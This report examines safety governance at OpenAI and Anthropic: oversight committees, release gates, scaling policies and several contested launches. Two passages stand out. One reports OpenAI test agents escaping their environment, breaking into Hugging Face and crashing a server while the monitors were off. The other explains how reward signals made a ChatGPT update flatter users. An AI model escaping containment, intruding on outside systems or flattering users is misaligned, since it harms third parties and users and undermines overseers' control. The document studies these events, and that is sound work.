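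The agreement also confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. This power matters because, under Version 2, the SAG recommends changes to the framework, including its thresholds, and the company's leadership decides on them. If executives raised a threshold, or lowered safeguards because of a rival, the SSC could still stop the model.

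OpenAI cannot withdraw from the California agreement on its own. It must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. A refusal by the committee therefore counts as a veto, since the chief executive cannot overrule it. Google, however, could rewrite its AI Principles at any time.

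It is less clear whether every major release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. Under the agreement, the SSC is to have an "effective approval right" that matches earlier practice, with details in a September 2024 board document. That document is not public, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) pointed out. Сизов's Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra.

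### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

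Kolter was under oath, but his answer also helped OpenAI, which needed to show that its nonprofit still had real control. He described the committee's interventions as requests rather than orders, though a request from a committee that can halt a release is hard to refuse. The campaign found his account encouraging but noted that it lacked detail about when and why the committee stepped in. It is also unclear which models the committee delayed and for how long. A two-day delay to finish a report would mean much less than a two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard.

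Even so, the informal delays may be as informative as the formal ones, since staff learn to bring better evidence when a committee sends back incomplete evidence. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely reviews major models.

### Staff and seats

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this job well. All its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026 the nonprofit had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

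Under the California agreement, OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, which could fix the committee's staff shortage. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, either its members do not think they need any, or the board has not insisted.

The board may be reluctant to insist, because until September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director on both boards must ignore shareholders when judging whether a model is safe but consider them when the company's board discusses revenue, though a long delay affects both safety and revenue. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors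 in any year by a two-thirds vote. They cannot remove Kolter this way because he has no seat on that board.

In its 2025 statement, the campaign also identified a financial incentive. The nonprofit holds a warrant entitling it to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee with a duty only to the mission should ignore this incentive, but the nonprofit would have more money for its charitable work if the company grew quickly.

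Events in summer 2026 tested the committee's access to information. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the cyber tests three days later. Its automated monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

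The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could have demanded better safeguards for the tests, but only if somebody had told it about the warning signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

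On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress in AI posed a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

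According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore seems to be the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. California's text refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, means someone already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware's requires only that there be two nonprofit-only directors.

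His appointment partly answers the criticism about overlapping boards and gives the committee a second machine learning specialist, who can ask about weaknesses in a test that a general or a lawyer might miss. But he is one of several members and has no more power than the others to find out what staff have not reported. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Kolter's two unnamed delays do not yet meet that standard.

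### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The Californian law penalizes developers that break their own published frameworks, and OpenAI chose this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under that law.

Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It lacks the rule to stop developing a Critical model, and it mostly covers released models, with internal use included only in some cases. It does not make the SAG responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. It also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the framework has sections on outside testing.

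The contrast on outside testing is smaller than the campaign implies, because in the Preparedness Framework OpenAI commits to such tests only when it thinks a model warrants them and they are available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader in other ways. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category dropped in Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and forbids release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

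The criticism is stronger on who makes the decision. In the new document, the SAG's recommendations inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk, but only the Preparedness Framework sets out the procedure for making them. If an executive skipped the SAG, OpenAI might violate the Preparedness Framework without violating the document that California can enforce.

OpenAI (2026) addressed this kind of concern in advance when it announced the new framework, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where OpenAI's practices go beyond the law. That division is reasonable if OpenAI keeps the voluntary Preparedness Framework up to date. But by September 2026 it was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. It still described the company as it was before the restructuring and did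 not mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Not For Private Gain welcomed the rewrite but complained that it came only after a serious incident.

No new version seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post dated 18 November, describes changes in practice. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

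The reviews start earlier than the old rules required for most models, which addresses the weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed. But the post is vaguer about who must agree. According to the post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under Version 2, the SAG is supposed to review every covered release, though the leadership can go ahead without it. The post may just be loosely describing a step that staff still follow each time. But if the new framework adopts the same wording, a launch could reach the chief executive without the SAG having seen it, and he could approve it without overruling anyone.

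## Contested releases at OpenAI, 2024 to early 2026

Between 2024 and early 2026, staff, testers or advisers questioned several of OpenAI's releases. The Preparedness Framework covered their concerns about testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risk in May 2024, but not a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users or a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

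GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework it had adopted in December 2023. Its leaders set a May 2024 launch date, and testers compressed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the Post's three main sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

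A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem, and in April he agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. The team did dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

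The fallback plan was sensible because it made a bad result easier to act on: OpenAI could reject the new version and still launch on time. But it could not help if a week was too short to find the danger. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results before advising the company's leaders, who had already chosen the date.

None of the Post's sources said that GPT-4o had failed a test or that anyone had advised against releasing it. Many employees expected it to pass and were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The episode is therefore evidence that OpenAI hurried the review, but not that it overruled the reviewers. Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

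### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to eight people familiar with the matter. They also described fewer resources and less time for reducing the risks (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing, and a current tester described the change as "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

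That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, whereas by 2025 the company could rerun existing automated tests. But people still need time to look for dangers those tests do not cover, and engineers need time to build safeguards.

When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published a few days after the story ran. The framework sets out what staff must test and write up but not how many days they get, so a rushed evaluation can comply with it. It is not publicly known who decided on the shorter schedules. Even insiders could find it hard to check whether the company had kept its promises. One former employee told Obsolete that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

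### The update that flattered people

Ten days after publishing Version 2, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It had made five major updates since May 2024, all by training the existing model further. OpenAI's review of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the method. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals reward answers for being correct, safe or pleasing to users, and the weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

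The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

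OpenAI checked the combined model in four ways. Automated tests measured its abilities and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company called "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI also measured how often models deceived users or made things up, but mostly to track its progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

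The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times, users preferred this version, known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, drawing on the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, said that HH felt off.

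Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to The Decoder, the team found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A product manager could reasonably hesitate to hold back a popular update over colleagues' vague unease, but would have found a specific complaint much harder to dismiss.

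OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It has not said who made the decision. The testers' unease deserved more weight than it got, because the A/B test shared a weakness with the training. Both relied partly on what users liked, and people often like flattery, so a flattering model could do well in both. The testers were instead judging the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

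The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its automated tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks. A former OpenAI employee argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should also have tested for sycophancy, but doubted that this would have settled the matter. That doubt is reasonable, because a test can measure how often a model flatters people, but somebody still has to decide how much flattery is too much and be able to hold back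 an update that users like.

### What can block a launch now

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to change which findings could hold up an update.

| Finding | Before the April update | After OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user could do direct harm | Could block a launch | Could still block a launch |
| The model deceives users or makes things up | Mainly a measure of progress | Can block a launch |
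| The model flatters users | No launch test | Tested before launch, and can block it |
| Expert testers are uneasy | Weighed against other evidence | Can block a launch even if A/B tests look good |

OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and "explicitly approve" a model's behaviour before each launch.

The new rule allows OpenAI to stop a launch on the kind of evidence it overrode in April. But OpenAI did not say who gives the approval or who can overrule a refusal, so the rule is incomplete as a form of sign-off. If the head of ChatGPT gives the approval, the same person must weigh the testers' unease against the growth figures. The rule appears in a blog post and not in the Preparedness Framework, so whether it lasts depends on the company's own practice. OpenAI does not seem to have published how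 many updates it has since blocked or changed on these grounds.

### Erotic conversations

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults, under a policy of treating "adult users like adults". He had not warned his staff. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, posing questions and helping define healthy use of AI.

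When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, all eight members opposed the plan. They argued that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Employees raised further concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships.

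OpenAI's planned adult mode for ChatGPT depended on keeping children out. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI estimated users' ages from their behaviour, and that at one point its system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them, though many would never have tried the feature. A stricter system would catch more minors but also treat more adults as children, and adults were already complaining of this, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

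Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had also opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January after a leave of absence. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, Landymore reported in Futurism. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. Either way, she had no special protection from dismissal while she was opposing a plan her chief executive had announced. At Meta, by contrast, only a vote of independent directors can remove the head of product privacy.

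OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September, reported that there was still no launch date.

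OpenAI faced several pressures before it shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers trained models on sexual material and found that the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company was also cutting side projects and closed its Sora video app the same week.

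The council's unanimous objection did not stop the plan in January, but it may have had more influence once engineers and investors had their own doubts. Some of the damage would also have fallen on OpenAI, which was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths, so the company's leaders had commercial reasons to do what their advisers wanted. If the feature had been expected to make a large profit and had come with a working age check, the advisers could not have prevented its launch.

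### Catastrophic and everyday harms

OpenAI's formal release gate covered only the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework. The company left flattery, emotional dependence and sexual content to ordinary product judgement. Trust and safety teams at social platforms dealt with similar harms, and they also had to argue with product managers over popular features.

The framework's original persuasion category had come a little closer to covering this kind of problem, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved that risk to the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The restrictions and investigations mainly govern use after release, so they are a weak substitute for a score that could delay a release. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change. Still, the old category would probably not have flagged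 the April update, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds may miss one that agrees with what they already think.

OpenAI's handling of long conversations is a less dramatic example of product judgement. In March 2025 it published research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on heavy users of ChatGPT. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, according to the New York Times text on the MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* page. The researchers' evidence was open to challenge, but users went without the reminder while it was in doubt.

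One can reasonably argue for treating the two kinds of harm differently, because OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in days but could not take back instructions for a biological weapon once a user had them. Requiring a full safety review for every change of tone would also delay improvements, including safer responses. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%.

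OpenAI can reverse an update more easily than it can reverse the update's effects on a person in crisis. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases do not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, and not all of them were connected with the April update, but they show why a product's scale matters. If a fault seriously harmed one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users under 18, it would harm 1,000 of them. No single conversation would look catastrophic, and the fault would fall outside the three dangers that the framework tracks.

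The Safety and Security Committee might be able to close part of this gap, since it can halt a release that the framework's thresholds would allow. It is not publicly known whether the committee considers emotional dependence or sexual content within its remit, and OpenAI did not mention it in the review of the April update. OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's behaviour does not clearly fill the gap either, because it concerns unwanted behaviour, and the erotic mode would have been a feature working as intended.

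## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether to approve a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's framework lets one executive approve it. Anthropic's rule comes from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the RSO is responsible for carrying out.

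Naming a Responsible Scaling Officer makes it clearer who made a decision. An Anthropic employee who thinks a model is unsafe knows whom to tell, and the board knows whom to question afterwards. Facebook's head of safety, by contrast, named nobody when a British parliamentary committee asked who was responsible. The role resembles that of the Qualified Person in a European drug factory, but the Qualified Person's duty is set by law, while the officer's comes from a company policy that Anthropic can rewrite.

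### Three versions of the rules

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each AI Safety Level (ASL) described what a model could do and the protections it would need. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

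Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and again in February 2026. The middle column below follows *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since the changelogs of two small updates in 2025 record no change to the 2024 governance rules. The last column follows the February 2026 text. In the table, "the trust" means the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

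| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves training and release | The procedural rules name nobody | The chief executive and the RSO, for each model that needs full testing | The chief executive and the RSO, mainly through a Risk Report every three to six months |
| The officer's duties | Make sure that staff carry out the policy | Also approve training and releases, check major contracts, oversee resources and interpret the policy | Much the same |
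| How staff report breaches | Anthropic promises an anonymous channel by the time it reaches ASL-3 | Anonymously to the RSO, with a route to the board if the report concerns the RSO | To the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO; a director receives reports about the RSO |
| What the board and trust hear | Test results, and a report from the RSO each quarter | Each decision to go ahead, before the company acts on it | Each decision, promptly after the chief executive and the RSO have made it |
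| What the company must ask them | The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust | The same | The same, and both must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals |

In 2023 the Responsible Scaling Officer mainly checked whether other people followed the policy. Since 2024 the officer has also approved decisions. This gave the officer more power but created a conflict of interest, because an employee who thought a release broke the rules had to report it to one of the two people who had approved it. The February 2026 version of the policy largely fixed this by adding other recipients for these reports. It also requires quarterly updates to the board on all reports of possible breaches, including those an investigation did not substantiate.

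The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. A Risk Report goes to both for "final review and approval", so on a literal reading either can block it. That would give the RSO an approval power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the policy does not bar the chief executive from going ahead anyway or from replacing the RSO with someone more likely to approve.

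Under the 2024 rules, the board and the trust learned of a decision before the company acted on it, so a director with doubts at least had a chance to object. Since February 2026 they have learned of it after approval, when the model may already be in use. Anthropic also separated Risk Reports from individual launches. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require the board to see it first.

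When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2024, it disclosed some of its own breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The argument is plausible, and most companies disclose less, but Anthropic did respond to a missed deadline partly by giving itself more time.

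Since 2024 the policy has also barred agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's exit agreements contained such restrictions until that year. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely as the company grew.

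### Who has held the post

Co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first RSO while also serving as chief technology officer. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, would succeed him. The policy does not name the current holder. Kaplan was probably still RSO in early 2026, because Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the "CSO" among the people who can veto big advances in capability.

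An executive in charge of research is well placed to understand a model and notice a weak test, but he also has a professional interest in the success of the work he is judging. American nuclear rules require quality staff to be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule, a standard that a chief technology officer or chief science officer would struggle to meet at a company competing to build better models.

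Kaplan also has a large financial stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he was due to keep about 239 million shares after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. A long launch delay could lower their value, but so could a disaster. However, a co-founder with that much wealth and standing has little reason to fear dismissal, unlike the Boeing engineers who worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

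However, Kaplan's protection is personal, and a successor from outside the founding group would not have it. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to keeping the post but has no rule on who appoints, pays or removes the officer, or on what other jobs the officer may hold. Meta's FTC order, by contrast, protects the head of product privacy from dismissal by executives.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

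The clearest public example of the process is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Version 2.2 of the policy required full testing of any model notably more capable than the last one fully tested. Staff had to map the ways someone could misuse the model, test it with its safety training removed, and estimate how much better it might become with further work. They then put their findings in a Capability Report for the chief executive and the RSO.

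A model crossed the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The baseline was what they could have achieved with the online resources of 2023.

Anthropic's policy required staff to treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold but decided that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

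The ASL-3 safeguards included filters that block attempts to get help with weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. Staff had to document these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which the chief executive and the RSO had to approve. They then had to tell the board and the trust before going ahead. Staff also checked that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up.

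On 14 May, eight days before the launch that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves against whom that security had to protect the weights. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

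Anthropic argues in its changelog that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model. But one thief could post the weights online, giving large numbers of people the unguarded model. Anthropic may still have been right that this was unlikely. The timing makes the change look like an adjustment to what the company could achieve by launch day, whether or not it was.

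An earlier update, on 31 March, had also dropped Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic now considered this unnecessarily complex, because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. The update defined a higher threshold for weapons, covering help to state programmes, but left the safeguards for it to a later version.

The board had to approve both updates after consulting the trust, so the two executives could not have weakened the standard alone. That is a better procedure than OpenAI followed with Astra. The Opus 4 case is good evidence that the policy made Anthropic add costly protection to a model it wanted to sell, but not that the RSO can refuse a launch, since the safeguards were ready and nobody is known to have asked for a delay.

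### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. By "scaling" it meant making models more capable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept a similar rule. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

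The February 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. The two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the speed of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
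- If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Both conditions are narrow. The first does not apply in a close race, because a rival will soon have a similar model, and a single careless rival is enough to rule out the second. The remaining promises to delay therefore cover a large lead or a field in which every company is careful. They do not cover a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, which is the case that worried people in 2023.

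The change also affects models below the "highly capable" level. Under Version 2.2, for example, Anthropic expected a model that could stand in for the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon to need ASL-4 safeguards, which the company would have had to specify before training or releasing the model. Under Version 3.4, it promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat, but it does not commit to meeting that recommendation alone.

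Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite. The first was a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can produce the result they all want. If careful developers stopped while others continued, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The second was that nobody could yet write precise rules in advance for very capable models. Anthropic had found its lists of required controls too rigid and preferred to ask whether a developer could make a strong argument for safety.

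The first reason has both a strength and a weakness. Suppose five labs each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only one of the five points. If all five reason this way, none will stop, even though they might all prefer that all of them stop.

The 2023 policy had already rejected this argument. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it said that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. By Version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 version made that reasoning central. Anthropic gave up the promise even though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

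Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that "the central principle is trust". The policy rests on flexible arguments, and Anthropic can change it at any time, so he sees little in it that would bind the company. He thinks its most important parts are the Risk Reports, the published safety goals and the requirement that several people approve big advances. The policy also matters outside Anthropic because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

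Anthropic could have dropped the old promise whenever its board agreed, so the promise was less firm than it sounded. But journalists and employees can see and point out when a company abandons a flat promise. The strength of a safety argument is a matter of opinion, and the chief executive and the RSO judge it first. Some readers took Version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the listed cases. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in others, and Version 3.4 states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic did limit or delay some of its models in 2026, which suggests that the promise was not its only reason for caution.

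### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is meant to have five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety and national security. It holds one special share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

Trustees have gained a larger role under the RSP. The 2023 and 2024 versions required Anthropic to inform and consult them. Since February 2026 the company has needed both their approval and the board's when an argument about rivals' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. In the example above, a lab that released its model because the other four would release theirs anyway would need that approval. The policy does not make clear who judges whether the argument played a major part, so the chief executive and the RSO may be the ones who decide whether they need approval.

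In April 2026 the trustees also gained the right to receive regular briefings and to order an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic now needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Such a review gives the trustees a source of information independent of management, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But the reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release while they work.

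If the trustees hear of a launch in time and believe it would be dangerous, they cannot refuse it unless the decision to launch relies on the argument about rivals. They can press the four directors they chose, who form a majority of the board, to stop the launch, and can replace those directors if they decline. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, so the board would have to do that too. These steps could take weeks, while a launch may be days away.

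The directors the trust elects need not be as financially detached as the trustees. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in 2025 as the trust's choice and is now the lead independent director. Financial Express reports that he held 9,410 shares, and that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more in the listing. The fund's gains would go to charity, but a director in that position still has some reason to want the share price to rise.

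All seven directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against Anthropic's public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. An Anthropic director deciding whether to support a delay could therefore lawfully give some weight to lost revenue, which a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not allowed to do. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so a shareholder would find it harder to complain if it did.

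### Control after the November 2026 listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Financial Express reports that a company called Founder LLC holds one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven co-founders each have one vote on how to use it. Each founder's ordinary shares carry about 1.6% of the votes, so with the special share the founders together control about 61%.

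Their votes fill the three board seats that the trust does not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Kaplan each have one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, so the people who approve Risk Reports also help choose three of the directors who supervise them. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the company's president, chairs the board.

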